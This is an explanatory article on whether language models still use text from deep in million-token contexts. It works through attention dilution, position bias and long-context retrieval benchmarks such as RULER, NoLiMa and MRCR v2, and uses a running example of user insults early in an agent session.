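# Do language models use information from deep in a million-token context, and can distant events shape their later attitudes?

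## What it means for a model to use old text

A large language model is a program that produces text a piece at a time, computing each piece from the text before it. In a chat, that text is the conversation so far. Many models now also work as agents. Software called a harness lets the model open files, run commands and continue without waiting for a person, and the output of those commands is added to the text. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, one of the strongest public models of late 2026 can run engineering work for days.

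An episode is one continuous conversation or agent task, from its first message to its last. The leading models accept about a million tokens at once, enough for hundreds of an agent's actions, so the start of an episode can be very far back from where the model is writing. A model can accept this much text without the early part still affecting what it writes.

### Tokens, windows and memory

A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes. It can be a single character, part of a word or a whole word, and in English it averages about four characters, or three quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The context window is all the text the model can take into account when it produces its next token. It includes the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and the response the model is writing, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*.

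Attention connects old text to new text inside the window. For every token, each of the model's many layers computes a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. To produce the next token, the model compares the current query with the keys of the tokens so far, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of the values. (Some designs compare the query with only some of the keys, to save computation.) The larger an old token's weight, the more it contributes to what comes next, so a token with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing even though it is still in the window.

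The keys and values of old tokens stay the same as new text arrives, so the software that runs the model stores them in a key-value cache rather than computing them again. The cache holds only what the model computed from the text in the window, and the software can delete it and rebuild it from the same text. Keeping it saves money. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* that reading cached text costs 5 to 10% as much as new input.

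The model itself keeps nothing between calls. The conversation looks continuous because the harness resends the whole transcript each time. Mason (2026), in *The Missing Memory Hierarchy*, found that across 54,170 calls from one heavy user's coding sessions, the average call took in 82,061 tokens and produced 88. A new episode begins with a new transcript, and ordinary use does not change the model's weights, the numbers that training fixed. So a user who insults an agent on Monday does not affect the agent that a colleague opens on Tuesday, unless some software wrote a note about the insult and loads it into the new window. Some products keep such notes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its own notes from previous sessions, according to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*.

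### How much a million tokens is

For older Claude models, a million tokens is about 750,000 words, at three-quarters of a word per token. Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) with Claude Opus 4.7. With it, a million tokens is about 555,000 words, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, so the same book takes up about a third more of the window. Google's *Long context* equates a million tokens with eight average English novels, or 50,000 lines of code. Page counts vary more. Google elsewhere equates a million tokens with up to 1,500 pages, while Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, or 2,500 pages per million tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, these estimates imply 500 words per page for Google and 300 for Anthropic.

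For agents, steps are a more useful measure than pages, a step being one call to the model and the action that follows. Park and colleagues analysed two public collections of real coding sessions. The average session ran to 99,000 tokens over 84 steps in one collection and 140,000 tokens over 87 steps in the other. At those rates a million tokens holds somewhere between 620 and 850 steps. (It also follows that a million-token episode is well out of the ordinary, since the average session in either collection would fill a seventh of the window at most.)

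Most of this text is tool results, such as file contents and command logs, rather than conversation. In Mason's sessions, tool results made up 79.4% of the bytes, the model's text 12.7% and the user's text 7.9%. Those figures cover one person's usage, but *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also found that tool results took the largest share in real sessions with several 2026 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

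Anthropic's simulation of a Claude Code session shows how the window fills. The token counts are illustrative. The user asks the agent to fix a bug that logs people out, and the agent opens four files, searches the code, edits two files and runs the tests. Grouped by kind, this is what enters the window:

| What enters the window | Tokens | Running total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Instructions, notes and tool lists loaded at the start | 7,850 | 7,850 |
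| The user's request | 45 | 7,895 |
| Four files | 6,900 | 14,795 |
| Project rules that load along with the files | 670 | 15,465 |
| Search results | 600 | 16,065 |
| The agent's explanation, edits and summary | 2,200 | 18,265 |
| Messages from an automatic formatter | 220 | 18,485 |
| Test output | 1,200 | 19,685 |

The files, search results and test output come to 8,700 tokens, nearly three quarters of everything added after the start, while the user typed 45 tokens. Bigger projects fill the window much faster. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports that a single run of a long test suite could add 30,000 tokens, more than this entire session.

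### Abuse at token 20,000

Suppose the fix has broken something else, and around token 20,000 the user types a hundred tokens of insults, saying that the agent is useless, that a child could have done better, and that it had better stop wasting people's time. The user then calms down and the work goes on as before. Can that message still affect the agent at token 900,000? By then, at the rates above, 550 to 750 steps have gone by, and the insults make up about one nine-thousandth of the text.

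The model can read the message only if it is in the input, which depends first on nominal length, the largest input the model's maker says it accepts. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's specification of that model, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens and a maximum input of 922,000, so the insults would still fit, with little to spare. It also depends on the product built around the model. In Claude Cowork, another of Anthropic's agent products, Claude Sonnet 5 has a window of a million tokens, but the software compacts the conversation at 500,000, replacing older text with a summary. The original insults could therefore be gone soon after the episode's halfway point.

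Effective length is the longest input at which a model still performs a given task to a stated standard. It has no single value, because it changes with the task and with the standard. AI Central's *The million token models*, a newsletter article about the models of spring 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% at a million tokens on a test called MRCR v2 and that Google's Gemini, with the same nominal length, scored 26.3%. With a standard of 75%, Opus has an effective length of at least a million tokens on that test and Gemini does not. One model can also do better at one kind of task than at another. In Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026), the maker reports 92.6% on RULER, which it presents as a measure of retrieval, at four million tokens, and 68% on LongBench v2, which it presents as a measure of reasoning. (The two tests also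 differ in length and difficulty, so the gap is not purely one between finding and reasoning.)

Models often perform worse as the input grows, even when the task stays the same. People call this context rot. Performance can also drop when the needed passage is in the middle of the input, which is known as being lost in the middle. The insults at token 20,000 are close to the start, so this second effect should be less of a problem for them.

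### Finding, reasoning and being influenced

There are three different things that "using" the insults could mean at token 900,000.

One way a model can use old text is to find a fact when asked. Someone might ask the agent what the user wrote after the first bug fix. The question makes the fact easier to find because it puts words about the user and the bug fix at the very end of the input, where attention can match them against the old passage. Google reports accuracy of about 99% for finding a single piece of information and lower accuracy for finding several.

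Working out whether the user's anger tended to follow the agent's mistakes requires reasoning over many facts. The model has to collect the insults, calm stretches and failed tests from hundreds of steps and put them in order. A few omissions can make the answer wrong, even if each item would have been easy to find alone.

Old text might also influence a model when nobody asks about it. Suppose a user is rude at token 20,000 and, much later, asks the agent to change a database. The agent makes the change, but it might explain less than it would have for a user who had been civil all along, apologise more, or stop asking questions when the request is unclear. Any of these would be an influence from the earlier rudeness, even though nothing in the request refers to it.

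A good score on one of these is weak evidence about the others. A model could recite the insults word for word on request and still write the same database change it would have written without them. It would score perfectly on retrieval tests, the most common kind of long-context evidence, but those tests don't measure whether the insults influenced what it wrote.

Failure is just as hard to interpret. In December 2023, Simon Willison, a programmer who keeps a public log of developments in language models, noted that Anthropic's Claude 2.1 had answered only 27% of questions about single sentences buried in a long input. The score rose to 98% when Anthropic added one line to the end of the prompt, which started the model's answer by announcing the most relevant sentence. The model had access to the buried sentences in both cases, so a failure to answer does not show that a model could not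 read the text. Claude 2.1 is old now, but the same is true of newer models.

Old text can also affect a model when no one asks about it, and a retrieval test would not detect this. In *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026), agents that kept their full history completed fewer tasks and used 2.68 times as many tokens as the best set-up, which pruned and summarised old material. Presumably the leftover text interfered with their work, though the added summaries may explain some of the difference. Even if the old text did interfere, that would not show that it can change how an agent treats a user.

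Some measures of use miss influence because they count only explicit references to the text. Park and colleagues found that agents later used only 27% of the tokens in tool results, counting a line as used if the agent later referred to a value in it, such as a file path or a number. This is a reasonable way to estimate waste, but it would count the insults as unused if they made the agent timid for the next 700 steps and the agent never mentioned them.

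### Direct reading, relay and carried record

If the insults do affect the agent at token 900,000, the effect has to get there somehow.

With *direct reading*, the model puts some of its attention weight on the original insults when it computes its next token. The insults must still be in the context window, with their keys and values in the cache, and attention must work across 880,000 tokens.

*Relay* needs neither. Suppose the agent writes a grovelling apology right after the insults. Each response, in Anthropic's description, "becomes part of a future input", so the next reply is written with the apology just behind it and comes out apologetic too, as does the one after that. By token 900,000 the agent may be continuing the tone of its last twenty replies, without any single step having had to reach far back in the context. The keys and values of those replies can also pass the effect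 along. The model computed them while the insults were in context, so they may carry traces of the insults that the wording does not show. Whether such a relay lasts is an empirical question, because the tone could fade at any reply, particularly with so much tool output in between.

A *carried record* is a summary, a note or a searchable log. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Cabral, 2026) describes how the harness typically summarises the history when the window fills. If the summary includes a line such as "user was angry about the broken fix and wants no more questions", that line can shape everything after it, even though the insults themselves are no longer in the context. If the summary lists only files and pending tasks, the user's anger can't affect later text by this route. A record can also pass from one episode to another, which the other routes cannot do by themselves.

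Old text can indirectly affect an agent that cannot read it. Claude Code can hand part of a job to a subagent, a second agent whose context window starts without the conversation history. The subagent cannot read the insults in that history, but it does read a task description written by the main agent. If the insults have made that description curt or over-cautious, they can affect the subagent's work too.

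### Attitude as something measurable

An attitude here is a lasting tendency in how a model speaks of, rates or treats someone or something, as measured in its outputs or internal states. The tendency has to show up after the subject has changed, so an apology in the very next reply is not enough. Researchers can look for it in the model's wording (how often it apologises or hedges), ratings (how willing it says it is to keep working with the user) and actions (whether it still asks questions, or skips a check it would normally run). They can also look for patterns in the model's internal activity that distinguish hostile from neutral treatment. These measures don't settle whether a model feels anything, but the question about token 900,000 can be answered without knowing that.

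A low rating of the user is poor evidence that earlier insults were already affecting the model's work. Asking how the user has behaved prompts the model to look for the insults, so it may form the rating only when asked. Its wording and actions during an unrelated task are better evidence, though noisier.

The natural way to tie a tendency to a particular event is a deletion test, which compares the model's behaviour with the old event present and with it removed, all else equal. The test detects different effects depending on what is kept equal. Suppose a researcher cuts the insults from the transcript but leaves every later reply in place. If the behaviour at token 900,000 changes, the model was using the original message, either directly or through its effects on the internal states of later text. If nothing changes, the insults may still be influencing the model through the apologetic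 replies they provoked, which remain in the transcript. To detect that influence, the researcher has to go back to token 20,000 and rerun the rest of the episode without the insults. This takes many runs, because two runs of the same agent diverge by chance even when the user is polite in both.

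## Theory: how attention carries or loses distant information

An agent at token 900,000 can directly read an insult from token 20,000 only if attention puts weight on text 880,000 tokens back. Attention weights add up to one, so a longer input divides the same total among more tokens.

### The dilution formula

Each layer of a model has many attention heads. Each head separately scores every earlier token by comparing the current token's query with the earlier token's key, and softmax turns the scores into weights. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results.

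Take an input of n tokens, of which k are relevant. Suppose every irrelevant token gets the score m and every relevant one gets m + Δ. An irrelevant token then adds e^m to the total, and a relevant token adds e^m · e^Δ. The factor e^m cancels, and the relevant tokens' share of the head's weight is

share = k·e^Δ / (k·e^Δ + n − k)

With an attention score gap of Δ = 10, one relevant token gets as much attention as 22,000 irrelevant ones combined. It therefore gets about 69% of the attention when there are 10,000 irrelevant tokens, but only about 2% when there are a million.

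| Relevant tokens (k) | Gap (Δ) | Share at n = 10,000 | Share at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One token | 10 | 69% | 2% |
| One event of 500 tokens | 2 | 28% | 0.4% |
| A pattern filling a tenth of the context | 2 | 45% | 45% |

The event and the pattern have the same gap, but the event's share of attention shrinks as the episode grows, because the event stays 500 tokens long. The pattern grows in proportion to the episode, so n cancels out of the formula and the pattern's share is the same at any length. By this arithmetic, a single outburst should lose its influence through direct reading in a long episode, but a habit of rudeness need not.

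In Mason's coding sessions, everything the user typed made up only 7.9% of the bytes, so a user could hardly fill a tenth of an agent's context with abuse. A pattern that fills 1% of the context would get 7% of the weight at the same gap. The agent's own apologetic replies could also count towards the pattern.

The gap matters more than the length because softmax exponentiates it. At token 900,000, the hundred tokens of insults from token 20,000 would get 0.08% of a head's weight with a gap of 2, and 71% with a gap of 10. To hold half the weight, a single token needs a gap of 9.2 among 10,000 tokens and 13.8 among a million. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that, with softmax, the gap has to grow with the logarithm of the length for a token to keep its share of the weight.

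A trained model can't keep widening the gap forever. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if scores stay within fixed bounds, every token's weight must eventually shrink in proportion to 1/n. A head trained on sets of at most 16 items spread its weight more evenly as the sets grew larger. But the proof doesn't establish the length at which this becomes a problem. A model that could produce a gap of 20 would still put 99.8% of a head's weight on one token out of a million.

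Designers can also make the gap grow automatically with context length. One method, SSMax, multiplies every score by s·log n, where s is a constant. A relevant token whose raw score is g higher than an irrelevant token's then gets n^(g·s) times as much weight, which is enough to offset n competitors if g·s is at least 1. Too much sharpening makes the head read only its top-scoring token. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) puts the boundary between this failure and spreading weight too thinly at a multiplier of log n or its square root, depending on how the scores are distributed. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) traces retrieval failures at the scale of a million tokens to this spreading of weight. It considers SSMax as a remedy, along with sparse attention that reads only a shortlist of documents.

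### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes one head in one layer, but a large model has many heads and layers. Most heads may pay almost no attention to the insults, while a few whose queries match hostile language pay them a lot. An average over heads would hide this difference. Training can also produce gaps much larger than 2 for text that was often useful to look up, but we cannot identify that text from the formula.

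A small weight is also not the same as a small effect. The head's output is a weighted average of values, and if the values of a million filler tokens point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel and leave a remainder of about a thousandth. An event whose own values agree could stand out against that with only 0.4% of the weight. (This is an idealised case. Real values have a good deal in common, so they cancel less well.)

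The formula's largest omission is that later tokens can relay an event's effect, since it counts only the event's original tokens as relevant. If the agent's next fifty replies are all a little more timid, an attention head can also pick up the effect from those replies, so k is no longer just a hundred tokens. A single event could then become a pattern that doesn't dilute as the context grows.

### Competition in real models

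Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, looked for dilution in open models of 1 to 24 billion parameters. They gave four of the models questions from BABILong, a test that surrounds the facts of a short story with unrelated text. Each question depended on one supporting fact. They kept that fact and added up to about 4,000 tokens of background, which multiplied the number of competing tokens by about 110.

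On average, 50 times as many tokens now outranked a token of the fact, and attention on the fact fell to 44% of its earlier level. Accuracy at choosing among six answers fell by 10 to 23 percentage points. The smallest drop, for Llama-3-8B, was within the margin of error.

Any one competitor had actually become easier to beat. The chance that a given background token outranked a token of the fact fell from 44–48% to 17–23%, presumably because the added text had less to do with the question than the story's other sentences did. The fact lost ground anyway because there were so many more competitors. Mudarisov and colleagues prove a simple version of this. If K tokens are needed, the context has L tokens, and each of the others has a probability p of outranking the weakest needed one, a head has to keep on average

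K + (L − K)·p

top-ranked tokens to be sure of having all K. Suppose p is one in a thousand. A ten-token fact then requires the top 20 tokens at a length of 10,000 and the top 1,010 at a million. The proof assumes that the competitors' scores are independent and come from one distribution, which the researchers did not verify for their models.

In a second experiment, they restricted every head to its highest-weighted tokens and measured how many tokens per head it took to bring the model's prediction error within 5% of normal. As the context grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens of web text, the number rose from 10 to 57 for Llama-3-8B and from 76 to 504 for Gemma-7B. Much of this requirement arises because deleting tokens also shrinks the head's output, so the increase doesn't by itself show that models use more information in longer contexts. When the researchers scaled the remaining weights back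 up to a total of one, Gemma-7B's requirement at 1,024 tokens fell from 226 to 7.

In these experiments, competition takes attention away from a fixed fact, at least in contexts of a few thousand tokens. None of them tested contexts close to a million tokens.

### Why position matters

The dilution formula treats all positions alike, so it cannot explain the lost-in-the-middle effect, in which models use information less accurately when it is in the middle of the context than when it is near the start or end. Researchers have proposed several causes, not all of which would give the insults at token 20,000 an advantage.

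The first is the causal mask, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) calculates its effect for a model in which every token spreads its attention evenly. With one layer, all positions influence the final token equally. With two layers, an early token can also influence the final token through any token in between. If positions are expressed as fractions of the input, an intermediate token at position z gives each earlier token a share of its attention proportional to 1/z. Adding up these shares over all intermediate positions from x to 1 gives a token at x an influence of ln(1/x) times an even share. The insults, at token 20,000 of 900,000, get 3.8 times an even share, and a passage at the midpoint gets 0.69 times.

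These indirect paths relay information through internal states, so the mask helps old text influence the output even when direct reading is weak. However, nearly all of this influence goes to the very first tokens. With H layers, the influence is (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!, which for 24 layers gives the insults about a billionth of an even share. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) had already reached the same result for attention alone, showing that with enough layers, all influence ends up on the first token.

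Residual connections prevent this in real models. Each layer adds its output to a token's existing representation instead of replacing it, so every token keeps much of its own content. This protects the influence of the most recent tokens, especially the last one, and slows the drift of influence towards the first. Together, these effects produce a U-shaped curve, with influence high at the start and end of the context and low in the middle. Chowdhury found this shape in an untrained Qwen2 model with half a billion parameters, at 2,048 tokens. After ordinary training the U was deeper, with the ratio between the highest and lowest influence rising from about 100 to about 1,000.

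Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, tested a similar theory on ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They measured how strongly each layer's attention changed the existing representation and used this to predict the influence of every position. Their error was 0.09, meaning the predicted influence would have to move by an average of 9% of the input's length to match the measured influence. The error for the theory without residual connections was 0.62. The agreement is good, but the main tests used inputs of only 256 tokens. Both theories also define influence narrowly, as how much a tiny change to a token would alter the output. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to retrieval accuracy for future work.

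A second cause is position encoding, which is how a model represents where tokens are. One method, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. Even with a penalty of 0.0001 per token (a figure chosen for illustration), text 880,000 tokens back would lose 88 points, more than any plausible advantage in relevance could offset. Mainstream models such as Qwen and Llama instead use rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, so that a score depends on the distance between two tokens. RoPE also tends to give nearby text higher scores, though without ALiBi's fixed penalty.

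Chowdhury argues that changes to RoPE treat only a symptom, since the untrained model showed the same U-shaped pattern with and without RoPE. This result doesn't show that RoPE is harmless in a trained model, whose queries and keys have adapted to it.

 

A third cause is the attention sink. Many heads put a large part of their weight on the first few tokens of the input, whatever those tokens mean. If a sink takes half of a head's weight, every other token's share is halved. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) treats this loss as more harmful at a million tokens than at four thousand. Sinks also seem useful. In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained small models from scratch to recall lists of 64 items. Models that had to recall the whole list tended to start from its beginning, and models that had to recall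 the last few items did best near the end. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks recalled items near the beginning and end better than those in the middle. When the researchers disrupted the sinks, the advantage of early items disappeared and recall of whole lists got worse, but recall of the last few items did not change.

An agent's context begins with its instructions. The insults come 20,000 tokens later, so they probably gain little from the attention sink at the first tokens.

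Training can reduce the weakness in the middle. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports that the model Hunyuan-A13B at first did poorly with facts 30 to 80% of the way through inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, and that further training on long texts substantially reduced the problem. This is compatible with Chowdhury, who presents the U as a starting point that ordinary training leaves in place but does not claim that it can't be overcome.

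### Few long distances in training

Training also gives models few examples of tokens that are far apart. In a training text of L tokens, L − i pairs are exactly i tokens apart, so a text of 2,048 tokens has 2,047 pairs of neighbours and a single pair at the maximum distance. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the distances in a widely used training collection, cut into pieces of at most 2,048 tokens. Distances up to 1,024 made up more than 80% of the total, and distances of 1,536 or more made up less than 5%.

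In a text of L tokens, the fraction of token pairs at least d tokens apart is about (1 − d/L)². Even if every training text filled a million-token window, only 1.4% of pairs would be 880,000 or more tokens apart, and most texts are far shorter than the window. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) likewise derives a bound showing that the less often a position contributes to training, the less training can be expected to change the attention it receives.

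To test whether this scarcity matters, An and colleagues trained two models of 1.3 billion parameters, one on texts of about 2,000 tokens and one on texts of about 4,000. They counted a length as effective if the model found at least two of four planted numbers. The model trained on longer texts reached an effective length of 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the other needed about a trillion. But both reached an effective length of 1,280 tokens after that distance had occurred about 100 billion times in their training, which suggests that effective length depended on how often a distance occurred in training.

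Their better evidence comes from an experiment without retraining, in which they changed the position numbers during use so that distant tokens appeared to be at distances the models had often seen in training. Across seven open models, scores on the four-number test rose by an average of 18 points. The models must already have been able to use the distant text, but unfamiliar distances made it harder.

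On this account, models should have trouble using information at the start of a long input, whereas the U-shape suggests they should use it well. In 13 open models, An and colleagues found that most failures involved information in the first third of the document, which is farthest from the question. Llama 3.1 8B, which has a window of 128,000 tokens, got much worse once the distance passed 90,000 tokens. The theories of the causal mask were tested on inputs of at most about 2,000 tokens, where every distance is common in training. Near the limit of a window, too little training at long distances may outweigh any advantage of being early, so the insults' position near the start helps less than it first appears.

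Longer training texts would give a model more practice at using distant information, but they also change what else it learns. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained models of 20 to 750 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of long books, with windows from 512 to 32,768 tokens. Scores on tests of language understanding and knowledge peaked at a window of around 2,048 tokens, prediction of ordinary text peaked at around 8,192, and both got worse with longer windows.

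The researchers' explanation is that a model needs to store less information in its weights when the context supplies it. They prove that the minimum a model must store to reach a given error rate cannot rise as the context gets longer, because a model can always ignore the extra context. The proof covers only this minimum, but their experiments suggest that models do store less. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with relevant documents beside each question, the models got better at using helpful documents but worse at answering without documents. Documents that supported a wrong answer also misled them more often.

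None of this is a limit on retrieval. If anything, it suggests that training on informative contexts makes a model more open to influence from anything in its context, which could include a user's hostility. Uzunoglu and colleagues did not vary how far back the misleading text was, so it is unclear whether the effect holds at long distances.

### How much a prefix can pass forward

Even if attention reaches the old text, a task may need more information from it than the model can bring forward. *Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) studies this limit with a simplified model of computation called a bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO. A BAPO splits the input into a prefix and a suffix, and must compute the answer from the suffix, a message of *a* bits computed from the prefix alone, and *b* tokens looked up in the prefix. The message has to be useful for any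 suffix, because a language model computes the internal states of old tokens without using the text that follows them.

A problem is easy in this sense if fixed values of a and b are enough at every length. Looking up an item at a known position is easy, since it takes one token and no message. Any process that can be tracked with a fixed number of states is also easy, because the message only has to encode the current state. For example, tracking whether the user has ever been abusive takes a one-bit message.

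Deciding whether a majority of items are of one type is hard because the message has to carry a running count, which takes about 8 bits for 200 items and 20 bits for a million. Looking up individual tokens doesn't reduce the number of bits much unless the model looks up nearly all of them. Following a chain of links from one item to another is even harder.

Schnabel and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on such problems without letting them write out any reasoning. The models mostly did well on the easy problems at every length. On the hard ones, even large models did no better than chance at 200 items. Similarly, when given hotel reviews, models were much better at finding one negative review than at judging whether most reviews were positive.

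Each of a large model's internal states consists of many numbers, so it is odd that the model should fail to pass on 8 bits. The limit is therefore a hypothesis about how trained models behave, and the researchers say they don't know its cause. The limit applies to a single step. They prove that with written reasoning, a 2-bit message and 3 looked-up tokens per step are enough to solve any problem a computer can solve, although the number of steps may be impractically large. The reasoning model o3 did very well on the hard problems, sometimes using more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

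Current models can reason in this way when someone asks how a user has behaved. An agent editing a database has no particular reason to tally the user's insults first, so the single-step limit may still apply to influence that nobody asks about. If so, a lasting effect of abuse would tend to be crude, because the agent could carry forward that the user has been hostile much more easily than that three messages were hostile and two hundred were friendly.

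### Predictions for large trained models

These theories are most useful for comparisons. They predict that a repeated pattern should hold attention better than a single event of the same kind, that distinctive text should be lost less easily than text resembling its surroundings, and that a model should be more reliable at finding one old fact than at weighing many. Experimenters can test each prediction by changing one thing at a time.

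Theory alone cannot give the size of an effect in a particular model. The size depends on the gaps that the model's heads produce for a particular piece of text, and the same insult can get 0.08% or 71% of a head's weight depending on the gap. Extrapolating from short inputs doesn't reliably give the size either. For Llama-3-8B on encyclopedia text, Mudarisov and colleagues found that heads needed 10, 18, 34 and 66 tokens as the context doubled from 256 to 2,048. A straight line fits these numbers exactly and implies about 31,000 tokens at a context of a million, but a power law that fits nearly as well implies about 18,000.

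A theory based only on softmax and the causal mask cannot explain why Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini, which have the same nominal context length, scored so differently on MRCR v2. The difference must come from training, design details or the way the test was run. The only way to find out how much distant text each model uses is to measure it.

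## Retrieval tests: finding a fact anywhere in a million tokens

Retrieval tests measure direct reading under favourable conditions, with a question that points to the old text. The tester puts a piece of information into a long input, asks for it at the end, and varies the input's length and how far back the information appears. Testers have made the tests harder several times since 2023 because models kept solving them, so a score means little unless we know which test it comes from.

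### Moving the answer through the input

Nelson Liu and colleagues named the lost-in-the-middle effect in *Lost in the Middle* (2023), a title that Salvatore and colleagues later reused. Liu's team gave the model real search questions, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. Then they moved that passage to different places in the list and changed nothing else, so any change in accuracy came from its position.

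Given 20 passages, one of which contained the answer, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered about 76% of the questions correctly when that passage came first, 54% when it came tenth and 63% when it came last. With no passages, it answered 56% correctly from what it had learned in training, slightly more than when the answer was in the tenth passage.

In a second experiment, the model received a list of paired random strings and had to return the partner of a given string. Some models did this almost perfectly at every position. A version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a longer window fell to 46% accuracy at its worst position with 300 pairs, but got every answer right when the researchers put the question before the list as well as after it. Seeing the question first lets the model take it into account while processing the list. The same change barely helped with the Wikipedia passages. An agent that reads insults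 at token 20,000 has no question beforehand to indicate that they will matter later.

### Single needles, RULER and NoLiMa

Also in 2023, the developer Greg Kamradt published the needle-in-a-haystack test. He inserted one sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park into a long series of Paul Graham's essays, then asked the model for the best thing to do in San Francisco. GPT-4 began to miss the sentence once the input passed about 73,000 tokens, mostly when the sentence was in the first half of the input. Within a few months, Google reported more than 99% recall at a million tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

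The needle was too easy to find, because a sentence about sandwiches stands out among essays about start-ups and the question repeats several of its words. Chroma's *Context Rot* warns that near-perfect scores on this test have led people to assume that models handle other long-input tasks equally well.

RULER, a 2024 benchmark from NVIDIA, has thirteen tasks. Some hide several needles or add decoys, and others require the model to follow a chain of variables or find the most common words. RULER defines a model's effective length as the longest input at which its average score stays at or above 85.6%, which is what Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, scored at 4,000 tokens. By this measure, GPT-4 had an effective length of 64,000 tokens, half its nominal 128,000. All the models tested accepted at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half met the threshold at that length. The threshold is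 arbitrary, and a model can meet it while failing badly at one of the tasks.

NoLiMa (2025) removes the word overlap between question and needle. The needle might be a sentence saying that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. Connecting them requires the fact that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% on short inputs to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and most other models lost more than half of their short-input score. In the dilution formula, shared words had been supplying much of the attention gap, so without them ordinary filler could draw attention away from the needle.

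These results come from models several generations old, so they are weak evidence of what a model of late 2026 can do. RULER is now easy enough that Subquadratic's model does well on it at four million tokens. The test designs are still informative, and NoLiMa's is the closest to the case of the insults, because a request to change a database shares no words with them.

### How MRCR v2 works

Companies have tested million-token inputs most often with MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution). OpenAI published the current form and corrected it in December 2025, which is why it is called "v2". Each problem is a long artificial conversation in which a user asks for short pieces of writing and a model supplies them. Several of the requests are identical but get different responses, and the tested model has to reproduce one of those responses.

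Here is a small example with three needles.

| Order | What the user asked for | Is it a needle? |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | A poem about herons | Yes, the first |
| 2 | A news article about glaciers | No |
| 3 | A poem about herons | Yes, the second |
| 4 | An essay about herons | No, right topic but wrong form |
| 5 | A poem about glaciers | No, right form but wrong topic |
| 6 | A poem about herons | Yes, the third |

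At the end, the user asks the model to repeat the second poem about herons and to put a given string of random characters before it. The model must find the heron poems, ignore the essay and the glacier poem, work out which heron poem came second, and copy it.

A program then does the scoring. A reply without the random string gets zero. Otherwise, the program compares the reply with the correct poem and computes

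match ratio = 2M / T

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total number of characters in the two texts. If the poem has 1,000 characters and the model copies it correctly but leaves out the last 200, M is 800 and T is 1,800, which gives a ratio of 0.89. Copying the wrong poem earns a little, because two poems on one subject share some strings of letters. The published score is the average over all problems, so 78% does not mean that the model got exactly 78% of the problems right.

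The hardest version has eight needles. If each piece of writing is perhaps 500 tokens long, a million-token conversation contains about 2,000 pieces, eight of which answer the same request. Those eight are much easier to confuse with each other than the sandwich sentence was with Graham's essays. Attention can't distinguish the third heron poem from the fifth by the wording of the requests, so the model also has to represent their order.

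A model that always found the eight needles but copied one at random would be right one time in eight, for a baseline score of 12.5% plus some partial credit. A model that scores 20% may therefore be able to read every needle but not tell which is which.

### Scores near a million tokens

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has the fullest set of early scores. Anthropic tested its own models and took the Gemini scores from Context Arena, an outside site that runs the test on many companies' models. Scores for the March and April 2026 models come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026), and Vellum's *Everything You Need to Know About GPT-5.5* reproduces them. OpenAI published the last two scores when it announced GPT-6 Astra.

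| Model | Released | Score, about 512,000 to 1 million tokens | Score on shorter inputs | Settings |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 18.5% | 10.8% | 64,000 tokens of reasoning allowed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 24.5% | 45.4% | High reasoning, run by Context Arena |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 32.6% | 58.5% | High reasoning, run by Context Arena |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 78.3% | 91.9% | 64,000 tokens of reasoning allowed |
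| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 76.0% | 93.0% | Maximum effort |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36.6% | 79.3% | As listed by OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 32.2% | 59.2% | As listed by OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 74.0% | – | As listed by OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | 73.8% | 91.5% | Best score at any effort |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 96.3% | 100% | Best score at any effort |

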